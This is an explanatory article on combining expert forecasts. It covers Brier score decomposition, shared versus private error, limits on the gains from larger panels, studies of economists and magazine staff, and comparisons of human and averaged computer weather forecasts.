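# How accurate pooled expert forecasts can be, and why they stay imperfect

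## What does it mean for a pooled forecast to be imperfect?

A pooled forecast combines several forecasts into one. The people or programs that supply those forecasts are its panel. Central banks, weather services, bookmakers and investors all use pooled forecasts. Laplace considered combining two estimates of the same quantity in 1818, and most forecasters trace the modern theory to a 1969 article by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 publications and found near-unanimous agreement that combining forecasts improves accuracy, and that simple methods such as averaging often do about as well as complicated ones.

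Pooling makes forecasts more accurate, but they still miss. A miss can mean that the panel did badly or that nobody could have done better. Telling the two apart takes a few definitions.

### Forecasts and ways of pooling them

A point forecast names one value, for example that inflation will be 2.4% next year. A probability forecast says how likely each possible outcome is. For an event that either happens or does not, one number is enough, such as a 70% chance that the home team wins. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, treat the probability forecast as more general because its mean or median gives a point forecast. A point forecast cannot be converted into a probability forecast, because a single value does not show how sure the forecaster was.

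Suppose five economists forecast next year's inflation at 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 5.8%. Their mean is 3.0%, and their median, the middle value, is 2.4%. The one high forecast raises the mean much more than the median, which is why some forecasters prefer the median, or a trimmed mean that drops the extreme values before averaging. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, found little consensus on whether the mean or the median generally does better.

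A majority vote suits questions with only a few possible answers. Each member names an outcome, and the most popular one becomes the panel's forecast. Voting ignores how confident the members are. If ten pundits each give the home side a 60% chance, their average forecast is 60%, but all ten vote for the home side, and the unanimous result suggests far more certainty than any of them has.

Prices can also serve as pooled forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 70%. Traders who risk more money have more influence on the price. Bookmakers' odds need an extra step because they include the bookmaker's margin. Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, divides the inverse of the odds on each result by the sum of the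 inverses. Decimal odds of 1.60 on a home win, 4.00 on a draw and 5.00 on an away win have inverses of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.20. These add up to 1.075, so the probability of a home win is 0.625 divided by 1.075, or about 58%.

### How forecasters keep score

Point forecasts are usually scored by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. If inflation turns out to be 2.5%, the squared errors of the five economists average 2.25, while their mean forecast has a squared error of only 0.25. The difference of 2.00 is the spread of the five forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. For any set of forecasts, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the members minus their spread. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives a short derivation of this identity, which goes back to Krogh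 and Vedelsby in 1994. Averaging therefore never does worse than the members do on average, and it gains more the more they disagree. It can still do worse than some members. Three of the five economists came closer to 2.5% than the mean did, but nobody knew beforehand which three would.

The Brier score squares the error of a probability forecast, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. His paper *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores ran from 0 to 2, twice as large as on the scale now common for yes-or-no events.

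Squaring the errors makes the score strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Suppose the home side has an 80% chance of winning a match. If the score used plain distances, a forecaster who said 80% would lose 0.32 on average and one who said 100% would lose only 0.20, so exaggerating would improve the score. With squares, the first loses 0.16 and the second 0.20. Hoessly (2025) shows in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that an error in the forecast probability raises the average penalty by the square of that error, whatever the true chance, so a forecast ten percentage points too high or too low adds 0.01.

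Measuring a forecast's accuracy takes more than counting correct calls. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds describe a forecaster who says 51% before every event that happens and 49% before every event that does not. This person gets the direction right every time, yet has a Brier score of about 0.24, barely better than saying 50% throughout.

A good Brier score depends on both calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen 70% of the time. Resolution is how far the forecasts separate cases in which the event is likely from cases in which it is not. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and no resolution, and is no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The meteorologist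 Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how the two qualities combine:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the three terms, sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated. Let group k contain n_k forecasts of probability p_k, and let o_k be the share of them in which the event happened. Let N be the number of forecasts in all and o the overall share of events that happened, or base rate. Then:

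- reliability = (1/N) × the sum over groups of n_k(o_k − p_k)²
- resolution = (1/N) × the sum over groups of n_k(o_k − o)²
- uncertainty = o(1 − o)

The "reliability" term, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so a forecaster wants it to be zero. The uncertainty term does not depend on the forecasts. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, describes it as the overall difficulty of the task. It is also the Brier score of someone who always forecasts the base rate, so *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) counts a forecast as useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term.

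Resolution on its own can mislead because it ignores whether forecasts point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. They have the highest possible resolution, but their reliability term is 1 and their Brier score is 1, the worst possible score.

### A hundred football matches

Suppose that the home side has a true 80% chance of winning in 50 of 100 matches and a true 60% chance in the other 50, with no draws. A forecaster who knows every chance exactly has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on the stronger home sides and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on the weaker ones, or 0.20 overall. The table compares this forecaster with some others, using averages over many repetitions of the same 100 matches.

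| Stated chance of a home win | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Winners picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 60%, the true chances | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 70 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 70 |
| 90% or 70%, ten points too high | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 70 |
| 50% every time | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | no pick |
| 100% every time | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 70 |

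The forecaster in the top row is as good as possible and still picks the wrong winner in 30 matches out of 100. Knowing exactly which home sides are stronger improves the Brier score by only 0.01 over forecasting 70% for every match. It does not increase the number of winners picked, because the home side is the favourite in every match. Forecasts that are ten percentage points too high lose all of that 0.01 improvement.

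Whether the top row is perfect depends on the definition. Brier reserved the word for forecasts that state certainty and turn out right. A perfect forecast by that standard must score 0, and Vieira (2026) proves in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* that this happens only if the forecast equals the outcome every time. Hoessly uses "perfect prediction" for a forecast that states the true probability, and lists the belief that a perfect model scores 0 among the common misconceptions about the Brier score. Both usages are reasonable, but a panel that scores 0.20 is imperfect by Brier's definition and could be perfect by Hoessly's.

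Scores also depend heavily on the matches. The best possible score would be 0.25 if every match were between equal teams, but just under 0.05 if every home side had a 95% chance of winning. A panel that scores well on easy questions may therefore know less than one that scores badly on hard ones. Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population and context.

Luck also affects scores, even when forecasters answer the same questions. In any set of 100 matches, the forecaster who knows the true chances beats the one who always says 70% only if the stronger home sides win at least six more matches than the weaker ones. The expected margin is ten, but about one time in nine it falls below five and the better forecaster gets the worse score.

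### Private, shared and unavoidable error

Real forecasters do not know the true chances. Suppose every member of a large panel overrates home sides by ten percentage points, perhaps because they all learned from old seasons in which home advantage was greater. Each member also misjudges each match by another ten points, up or down at random and independently of the others. A single member's expected score is then 0.22. Of this, 0.20 would remain even if the member knew the exact chances, 0.01 comes from overrating home sides, and 0.01 comes from the member's random misjudgements.

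Those individual misjudgements are private error, which other members do not share, so they tend to cancel when the panel averages its forecasts. The expected score falls from 0.22 to 0.215 with two members, 0.211 with ten, and practically 0.21 with a thousand. It does not fall below 0.21 because the tendency to overrate home sides is shared error. If a thousand forecasts are all ten points too high, their average is also ten points too high.

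In practice, forecasters' errors can overlap to any degree, and averaging helps less the more strongly they move together. Wang and colleagues note that errors cancel best when forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth, but that this rarely happens because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* likewise traces correlated errors largely to shared information. The effect of a mistake often depends on where it enters. A pundit who misreads a league table makes a private mistake, but if the newspaper misprints the table, everyone who relies on it makes the same one. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for messages within a group: distortions that affect one receiver can average out, whereas distortions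 in the common record can look like evidence to everybody.

The remaining 0.20 is unavoidable error from deflected shots, refereeing decisions and everything else that no one could have known before kick-off. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts predicting a die roll with predicting the return of a comet. Even an ideal forecast of a die leaves a large error on individual rolls, which more data or better models cannot reduce. Point forecasts also have unavoidable error. The best point forecast of a fair die is 3.5, a number the die cannot show, and its mean squared error is about 2.9.

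### The panel ceiling and the predictability limit

The panel ceiling is the accuracy that a pooled forecast approaches as more forecasters of the same kind join. The predictability limit is the best accuracy that any forecaster could reach with the information obtainable at the time. For the panel that overrates home sides, the ceiling is a Brier score of 0.21 and the limit is 0.20. Terminology varies. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) mentions the phrase "predictive ceiling" for the limit on all prediction, not for what a particular panel can reach.

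How accurate a panel can be depends on how someone pools its forecasts as well as on who sits on it. An analyst who had noticed the members' habit in earlier seasons could subtract ten points from their average and bring the score to 0.20 without replacing anyone. An average can also fail to use everything the members know. Suppose one scout has heard that the home striker is injured and another that the home goalkeeper is, and each lowers the home side's chance by ten points. Their average falls by ten points, but someone who knew of both injuries might lower the chance by twenty. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that no one can tell from the forecasts alone which part of each comes from private information and which from information everyone has, so an average cannot give the two parts different weights.

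The predictability limit also depends on what information is available. Suppose that the team sheets, which clubs publish shortly before kick-off, split the 50 matches with a 60% chance into 25 with an 80% chance and 25 with a 40% chance. The best possible score for the whole set then improves from 0.20 to 0.18, and the best forecaster picks 75 winners instead of 70. Some error that was unavoidable before the team sheets came out is now avoidable. Yan and Rahal argue that any statement about how predictable something is holds only relative to a body of information, and that no one can be sure of having removed all the error that could in principle be removed. The football example stipulates the true chances, but nobody can observe them for real matches, so we cannot tell from a panel's score of 0.21 how much of its error was unavoidable.

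People who use forecasts may be able to reduce shared error by finding different forecasters or correcting a known bias. Because other error is unavoidable, they also need plans that allow for a wrong forecast. People who model experts must choose whether to give a panel a perfect signal, which always reveals the outcome, or an imperfect one, which only changes the outcome's probability. A perfect signal leaves both shared and unavoidable error out of the model, however many experts it includes.

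## Why does adding more forecasters stop helping?

In the football example, a panel of a thousand scores hardly better than a panel of ten. Similarly, the average of a few point forecasts is clearly better than a single forecast, but the average of many is only slightly better than the average of a few, and its error does not approach zero. The lowest error that averaging can reach depends on how strongly the forecasters' errors are correlated.

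### The error of an average

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, derive a formula for the error of an average of k forecasts. They begin with a simple case in which each forecaster's error, meaning the forecast minus the outcome, averages zero over many occasions and has the same variance, s². Each forecaster's mean squared error is then also s². Any two forecasters' errors have the same correlation, r, so their covariance, the average product of the two errors, is rs².

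The error of the average forecast is the average of the k individual errors:

error of the average = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k)/k

Squaring the sum in brackets produces k squares, such as e₁², and k(k − 1) cross products, such as e₁e₂. The squares average s² each and the cross products average rs² each. Dividing the total by k² gives the mean squared error:

mean squared error = [ks² + k(k − 1)rs²]/k² = (s²/k)(1 + (k − 1)r)

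The same expression in another form is easier to interpret:

mean squared error = rs² + (1 − r)s²/k

The first term, rs², is shared error. It does not depend on k, so adding forecasters does not reduce it, and it is therefore the panel ceiling. The second term is private error, which shrinks as the panel grows.

Suppose s² is 100 and r is 0.6. The mean squared error is then 60 + 40/k, which is 100 for one forecaster, 68 for five and 62 for twenty. It never falls below 60. The improvement looks smaller in the forecast's own units, because the square root of the mean squared error falls only from 10 to 8.2 with five forecasters and to 7.7 with an unlimited number. The table gives the mean squared error for other correlations.

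| Forecasters averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 95 |
| 5 | 20 | 44 | 68 | 92 |
| 10 | 10 | 37 | 64 | 91 |
| 20 | 5 | 33.5 | 62 | 90.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

A large enough panel would remove all the error only if the correlation between forecasters' errors were zero, which Diebold and colleagues regard as unrealistic for economists, whose information overlaps. Negative correlations would be better still. Two forecasters whose errors always offset each other would have a perfect average, but a large panel cannot work like that because a third forecaster cannot err in the opposite direction to both of the others. Since a mean squared error cannot be negative, the formula implies that r cannot be lower than −1/(k − 1), which is −0.05 for a panel of 21.

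For any correlation r below 1, five forecasters achieve 80% of the improvement that an unlimited panel would bring, ten achieve 90% and twenty achieve 95%. The correlation determines the size of the total improvement but does not change these percentages. Different weights would not help in this simple case, since equal weights are best when all the variances are equal and all the correlations are equal.

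The errors considered so far average zero. A bias b that all the forecasters share adds b² to the mean squared error, whatever the size of the panel. A bias of 5 adds 25, so the mean squared error becomes 125 for one forecaster, 93 for five and 85 for an unlimited number. Some real panels forecast consistently too high or too low for long periods.

### How many independent forecasters is a panel worth?

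If n forecasters of the same quality had unrelated errors, the mean squared error of their average would be s²/n. Setting this equal to the error of a panel with correlated errors and solving for n gives the number of independent forecasters that the panel is worth:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

When the correlation between forecasters' errors, r, is 0.6, five forecasters are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and twenty are equivalent to 1.6. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent forecasters, n, approaches 1/r, or about 1.7. Two forecasters with unrelated errors, if they could be found, would therefore be more accurate than a thousand forecasters from this panel. Even a correlation of 0.1 limits any panel to the equivalent of ten independent forecasters.

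This way of counting comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They model a decision maker who receives estimates from several sources and knows the joint distribution of the sources' errors, meaning how large each error tends to be and how the errors move together. They focus on the multivariate normal distribution, in which each error follows a bell curve, because it is mathematically convenient and often a reasonable approximation. In this model, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and the upper bounds on the precision of their combined information tend to be "remarkably low". A later note in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), called the result surprising and offered an intuitive explanation. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining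 Experts' Probability Assessments*, also shows that a group of dependent experts is worth no more than the same number of independent ones. He gives the exact equivalent number in some cases and upper and lower bounds in others.

Clemen and Winkler also compared the value of sources to a decision maker with the expected value of perfect information, which is the most that someone should pay to learn the outcome in advance. Suppose a firm's loss in dollars is the square of the number of units by which its production plan misses demand. Its own estimate of demand has a mean squared error of 300, so perfect information would save it $300 on average. The firm can instead consult forecasters with s² = 100 and r = 0.6, whose errors are unrelated to its own, and combine their average optimally with its estimate. One forecaster reduces its expected loss from $300 to $75, five reduce it to about $55,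 and an unlimited number reduce it to $50. The first forecaster is therefore worth $225, the next four about $20 in total, and all further ones about $5 in total. The remaining $50 is the gap between the value of unlimited forecasters and that of perfect information. Clemen and Winkler found that this gap can be considerable and that the value of each additional source can fall rapidly.

In many cases, consulting many experts is therefore not worthwhile, as *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes from the same calculation. The paper adds that agreement among judges differs widely between fields. How much a particular panel can gain therefore has to be estimated from data.

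### Professional forecasts of US growth and inflation

Some of the best data come from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists that began in 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990, and about 40 forecasters have taken part in each round since then. Diebold and colleagues used the survey's forecasts of output growth and inflation one to four quarters ahead, from the last quarter of 1968 to the second quarter of 2023.

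A computer used random draws to estimate the mean squared error of a typical group of each size, because 40 forecasters can form more than 100 billion different groups of 20, far too many to check. For each quarter, it picked k forecasters at random and averaged their errors. It then squared each quarter's average, took the mean over all the quarters, and repeated the procedure 30,000 times for each group size up to 20. This method also works when people join and leave, which is common in this survey. The average participant stays for 15 quarters.

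The researchers then chose the values of s² and r that made the formula best fit the results. The table shows some of their estimates. The fourth and fifth columns give the mean squared error of an average as a percentage of a single forecaster's, and the last gives 1/r.

| Forecast | s² | r | Five forecasters | Fifteen forecasters | Most independent forecasters the panel can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
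| Growth, one quarter ahead | 18.6 | 0.80 | 84.1% | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Growth, four quarters ahead | 23.3 | 0.83 | 86.5% | 84.2% | 1.2 |
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 3.7 | 0.58 | 66.4% | 60.8% | 1.7 |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 6.1 | 0.63 | 70.4% | 65.5% | 1.6 |

At the one-quarter horizon, averaging five forecasts reduces the mean squared error by about a third for inflation and about a sixth for growth. Adding ten more forecasts reduces it by less than six further percentage points for inflation and less than three for growth. Diebold and colleagues conclude that averaging five to ten forecasts achieves most of the possible gains. For growth, the root mean squared error falls from 4.3 percentage points with one forecaster to 3.9 with an unlimited number, so even a huge panel would often make large errors.

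The formula fits the survey data almost perfectly, even though real forecasters do not all have the same variance or the same correlation with each other. Diebold and colleagues explain the fit with a theorem. For any set of forecasters whose errors average zero, the mean squared error of a group of k, averaged over every possible group of that size, is (s²/k)(1 + (k − 1)r), where s² is the average variance and r is the average covariance divided by the average variance. This holds because every forecaster appears in the same number of groups, and so does every pair, so only the average variance and average covariance affect the result.

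For example, suppose that three forecasters' errors have variances of 60, 100 and 140. The covariance is 30 between the first and second forecasters, 60 between the first and third, and 90 between the second and third. The average variance is 100 and the average covariance is 60, so r is 0.6. The three possible pairs have mean squared errors of 55, 80 and 105. The average of these is 80, the same as for two forecasters who fit the simple case.

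The good fit is therefore not evidence that economists' errors are equally correlated. Formal tests rejected equal correlation for both growth and inflation. Diebold and colleagues also looked at ten forecasters who took part throughout 2010 to 2019. For growth, every covariance was within 10% of the median, so the simple case is a fair approximation. For inflation, many variances and covariances were further from the median, some by more than 30%. The formula implies that the gains from adding forecasters fade quickly for every panel, so this pattern is not specific to economists. The values of r do come from the survey, and they are high.

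The theorem also concerns only the average group. In the example of three forecasters, the best pair has a mean squared error of 55, compared with 73 for the average of all three, but the user would need to know beforehand which pair to choose. Someone who picks at random could just as easily get the pair with an error of 105, and a larger panel protects against that. Diebold and colleagues therefore warn that a small average gain does not necessarily mean that surveys have too many participants, although they also suggest that the US survey might manage with fewer.

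### Magazine staff, statistical methods and econometric models

Panels outside economics follow a similar curve. Ashton and Ashton (1985), in *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, asked 13 executives, managers and sales staff at Time, Inc. to forecast how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine sold in each year from 1965 to 1978. All of them worked for the company's other magazines and had at least eight years' experience of such forecasting. Each person made 42 forecasts, three for each year, using the data available after the first, second or third quarter. For each forecast they received five facts: the quarter, the total number of advertising pages in it, the numbers of pages for liquor and for cars, and the number of pages already booked for the year. The cases came in random order and without dates, so nobody knew which year they were forecasting.

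Ashton and Ashton formed every possible group of each size, for example all 286 groups of three, and measured how far each group's average forecast missed, as a percentage of the pages sold. The average error was 10.5% for one person, 8.9% for two, 7.7% for five and 7.2% for all 13. Averaging five people's forecasts therefore achieved 85% of the improvement from averaging all 13. The formula gives 87%, although it applies to squared errors and Ashton and Ashton used absolute ones.

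Larger groups also reduced the risk of a very bad forecast. The worst individual missed by 20.2% on average, the worst group of five by 12.6% and the worst group of twelve by 7.9%. An executive at the company told Ashton and Ashton that an improvement of 60 pages a year would be significant and 100 pages extremely important. An average group of three improved on a single forecaster by at least 60 pages, but the whole panel improved by only 95. Unequal weights based on the executive's ranking of the 13 people did better, with an average miss of about 5.7%.

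In 1983 Makridakis and Winkler averaged forecasts from statistical methods rather than people, using data from the M-Competition, a contest between methods for extrapolating time series. They report in *Averages of Forecasts* that averaging more methods improved accuracy and made it depend less on which methods they chose, but each extra method helped much less than the one before. Ashton and Ashton found the shapes of the curves in the two studies extremely similar, though the magazine staff made smaller errors.

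When forecasters are very similar, adding even the first few helps little. Clemen and Winkler's *Combining Economic Forecasts* (1986) compared four leading econometric models of the US economy on forecasts for 1971 to 1982. For growth in nominal gross national product one quarter ahead, the models' mean squared errors ranged from 18.9 to 21.6, and the error of their average was 18.2. By the theorem of Diebold and colleagues, these figures imply an r of about 0.87. Across eight such comparisons, covering two measures of output and four horizons, the average beat the best single model only twice. It usually came close, though, and nobody could have been sure in advance which model would be best.

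Dependence is harder to detect in some other fields. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, examined 28 expert panels from studies at Delft University of Technology. They recorded whether each expert's central estimates were above or below the true values, and calculated how strongly these results were correlated between experts. The average correlation was about 0.55 among eight experts in a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission, and 0.32 among five investment managers who forecast office rents. These figures ignore the size of the errors, so they are not directly comparable with r. In about half the panels, the data were compatible with independence, which Kallen and Cooke took to suggest that dependence may be weaker than many people expect.

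Kallen and Cooke partly acknowledge that some panels may have seemed independent only because they answered too few questions with known answers to reveal a real correlation. Most of the panels that seemed independent had answered few such questions. Of the 12 panels with at least 15 such questions and a reported test result, 11 showed statistically significant dependence, and the exception was the panel of investment managers.

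### Why forecasters' errors move together

Forecasters often work from the same data, as everyone on the *Time* panel did. For economists, the equivalent of the misprinted league table is a faulty official statistic, such as a first estimate of last quarter's output that is too high. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses how a decision maker should treat experts whose opinions are dependent because they share data.

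Forecasters with the same training can make similar errors even when they use different data, because they tend to share the weaknesses of the methods they learned. Diebold and colleagues link the higher correlation for growth to the models economists use. Simple models that extrapolate from recent quarters are hard to beat for short-term US growth, so the forecasts are close together. Inflation is more complicated, which gives economists reason to consider a wider range of models, so their forecasts differ more and averaging helps more.

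But errors would be correlated even among forecasters with nothing in common, because each forecast is compared with the same outcome. No economist forecasting US growth for the spring of 2020 a year earlier could have allowed for the pandemic lockdowns, so all of their forecasts were too high, however independently they had worked.

A surprise of this kind can make most of a panel's forecasts too high, or most of them too low, in a given quarter, even if the panel's errors average zero over the years. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) analysed more than ten thousand forecasting contests from the same US survey and rejected the common assumption that individual forecasts scatter symmetrically around the true value. Either surprises or a lasting bias could produce that result.

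A little algebra shows why the correlation cannot tell these causes apart. Each forecaster's error consists of a mistake that the whole panel makes, plus a private mistake, minus the surprise in the outcome. Let C, W and U be the variances of the common mistake, the private mistake and the surprise, and suppose that the three are unrelated. Then:

- s² = C + U + W
- r = (C + U)/(C + U + W)

Both expressions include the common mistake, C, and the surprise, U, only as the sum C + U, so we can't use them to work out the size of each. This sum is also the panel ceiling. Four imaginary panels with the same ceiling illustrate the problem.

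| Panel | Common mistake, C | Surprise, U | Private mistake, W | s² | r | Panel ceiling | Predictability limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but noisy | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 60 |
| Misled | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 10 |
| Skilled | 0 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 0.86 | 60 | 60 |
| Flawless | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 1.00 | 60 | 60 |

The sound and misled panels have the same r, and their errors fall in the same way as members are added. Yet when both panels are large, the sound one is almost as accurate as anyone could be, while most of the misled one's remaining error is avoidable. A high correlation is not necessarily a bad sign. The skilled panel has a higher r than the sound one only because its members make smaller private mistakes. Flawless forecasters would all give the same best possible forecast, so their correlation would be 1 and adding more of them would not help.

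How much the members disagree also does not show whether a panel is sound or misled. The spread reflects only private mistakes, so for five members of either panel it averages 32, the difference between 100 and 68.

The US survey leaves the same ambiguity. Diebold and colleagues estimate that the shared part of the mean squared error for growth, rs², rises from 14.9 one quarter ahead to 19.3 four quarters ahead, while the private part rises only from 3.7 to 3.9. The shared part could grow because a longer horizon leaves more time for surprises, or because a method many forecasters use is less accurate at longer horizons.

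Separating the two requires evidence from outside the pooled forecast, such as a better forecast made from the same information. Ashton and Ashton produced such forecasts by fitting a regression, a statistical formula that weights each input according to past results, to the same five facts the magazine staff had received. Its forecasts for the last four years missed by 4.2% on average, against 7.2% for the simple average of all 13 people over all 42 forecasts. The comparison favours the regression, which drew on the actual sales of earlier years, and the two figures cover different years. But the best of the 13 people missed by only 3.9% over the same 42 forecasts, so unless that person was very lucky, close to half of the panel's error was avoidable.

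## How accurate are pooled weather forecasts, and how far ahead can they reach?

Weather forecasting offers unusually good evidence of that kind. Forecasters make predictions every day and soon learn the outcome. Researchers can also rerun a model of the atmosphere from slightly different starting conditions to see how much the forecast changes.

### Averaged guidance and human forecasters

Since the 1970s, the US National Weather Service has turned the results of large computer models into local forecasts using model output statistics, which are formulas that statisticians fit to past cases. For example, if it rained on 60% of the days when a model predicted 80% relative humidity, the formula gives a 60% chance of rain the next time the model predicts that humidity. Each computer model has its own formulas, and the average of the resulting forecasts is a pooled forecast that uses programs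 in place of human experts.

*Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, by Baars, Mass and Albright, compared an average of four such programs with the Weather Service's human forecasters, using forecasts for 30 US cities from July to early November 2003. Every city had a Weather Service forecast office, so the forecasters knew the local weather well. The table gives the average size of the temperature error, in degrees Fahrenheit, and the Brier score for rain in 12-hour periods. The bottom row shows the best result from any single program in each column.

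| Forecast | High, day 1 | Low, day 2 | High, day 2 | Low, day 3 | All temperatures | Rain (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 2.04 | 2.26 | 2.51 | 2.60 | 2.35 | 0.094 |
| Average of four programs | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.29 | 0.090 |
| Best single program | 2.39 | 2.30 | 2.90 | 2.58 | 2.56 | 0.093 |

The human forecasters were slightly better on daytime highs, and the programs' average was better on overnight lows and on rain. Their overall errors differed by only 0.06°F. Averaging made a larger difference. The four programs missed by 2.63°F on average, while their pooled forecast missed by 2.29°F, or 13% less. If the averaging formula applies, this implies a correlation of about 0.7 between the programs' errors, so averaging the four reduced error about as much as averaging 1.3 independent programs would.

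The human forecasts were not independent of the programs' forecasts either. Both predicted temperatures that were too low in summer and too high from mid-September, and their biases rose and fell together, although the human bias was a little smaller. Baars and colleagues take this as a sign that forecasters relied heavily on the programs and knew something of their faults. Adding the human forecast to the average would therefore have left much of the seasonal bias.

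*The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (Mass and Baars, 2005) extended the comparison to a full year at 29 locations, using three programs. The simple average matched or beat the human forecasters at nearly all locations, and an average that gave more weight to programs with better records did better still. Human forecasters compared best with the programs on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal for the season. The earlier study looked instead at days when the temperature changed by at least 10°F from the day before, and found that the human forecasters missed by 3.64°F and the average by 3.48°F. The two results are compatible because a day can be far from normal for the season without differing much from the day before, as on the fifth day of a heatwave.

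Heavy rain is harder to forecast. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, examined a national US centre's forecasts of where at least an inch of rain would fall in a day. Their main measure, the threat score, is the area where heavy rain was both forecast and observed, divided by the area where it was either forecast or observed. For the first day ahead, the centre's human forecasters scored 20–40% higher than two US models over two decades, and 5–15% higher than the leading European model from 2008 to 2012. But in 2012 they did no better than an automatic blend of US, European, Canadian and British models that adjusted for bias and was ready an hour before their forecast.

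The human forecasts were also partly pooled, because beyond 36 hours the centre's forecasters almost entirely blended models, using their own judgement. Errors were still large despite this pooling. The main US global model had a threat score of only 0.25 in 2012, which means that the areas where it predicted heavy rain and the areas where it fell overlapped in a quarter of their combined extent. Novak and colleagues estimate that, at its long-term rate of improvement, the model would need about 13 years to reach the score the human forecasters had at that time.

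### How good are forecasters' probabilities?

An average of probabilities is more useful if the forecasters who supply them know how uncertain they are. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, tested whether working Weather Service forecasters do. Two forecasters in Denver gave temperature ranges that they thought had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the next high or low. In 132 forecasts, the temperature fell within the 50% ranges 45% of the time and within the 75% ranges 73% of the time, which is good calibration for such a small sample.

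Two colleagues in the same office instead gave probabilities for ranges of fixed width, and they were overconfident. They gave five-degree ranges a 60% chance on average, but the temperature fell within them only 46% of the time. For nine-degree ranges, they gave an average chance of 80%, and the temperature fell within them 66% of the time. Two forecasters in each group are too few to tell whether asking for a range produces better calibration than asking for a probability, or whether the first two forecasters were just better calibrated.

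In Great Falls and Seattle, 15 forecasters estimated the chance of rain after looking at everything except the computer guidance, then estimated it again after seeing the guidance. On average they moved about a fifth of the way towards it, in effect pooling the two forecasts with a weight of 80% on their own judgement and 20% on the guidance. Their scores hardly changed. On its own, the guidance scored slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls but worse in Seattle, where its average chance of rain was 43% and theirs was 35%.

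A third experiment, in St. Louis, revealed an error that forecasters shared, so averaging their forecasts would not remove it. Fourteen forecasters gave the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. The chance for the area should normally be higher than for any one gauge, because rain anywhere in the area counts. On 89% of occasions they gave the area the same chance as the gauge where they thought rain most likely, and on a further 8% they gave it a lower chance.

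For ordinary forecasts of rain and temperature, though, *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded from several US programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities. Averaging forecasts makes them more accurate. In 1963 the meteorologist Frederick Sanders analysed forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and found that the average forecast of two or more people with similar experience was more skilful than the best individual's. Winkler, Murphy and Katz tried several ways of combining rain probabilities in 1977. According to Clemen's summary, the simple average did well against methods that used forecasters' past records, and accuracy generally improved as more forecasts were combined.

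Pooled forecasts can be good even when the forecasters are novices. Mass (2019) ran a contest, reported in *The Genius of Crowd Weather Forecasting*, in which students on an introductory course predicted temperature and the chance of rain at Seattle's main airport. Their average forecast was considerably better than the local Weather Service office's. A contest at one airport over one term is weak evidence by itself, but the result is consistent with the larger comparisons of averaged guidance.

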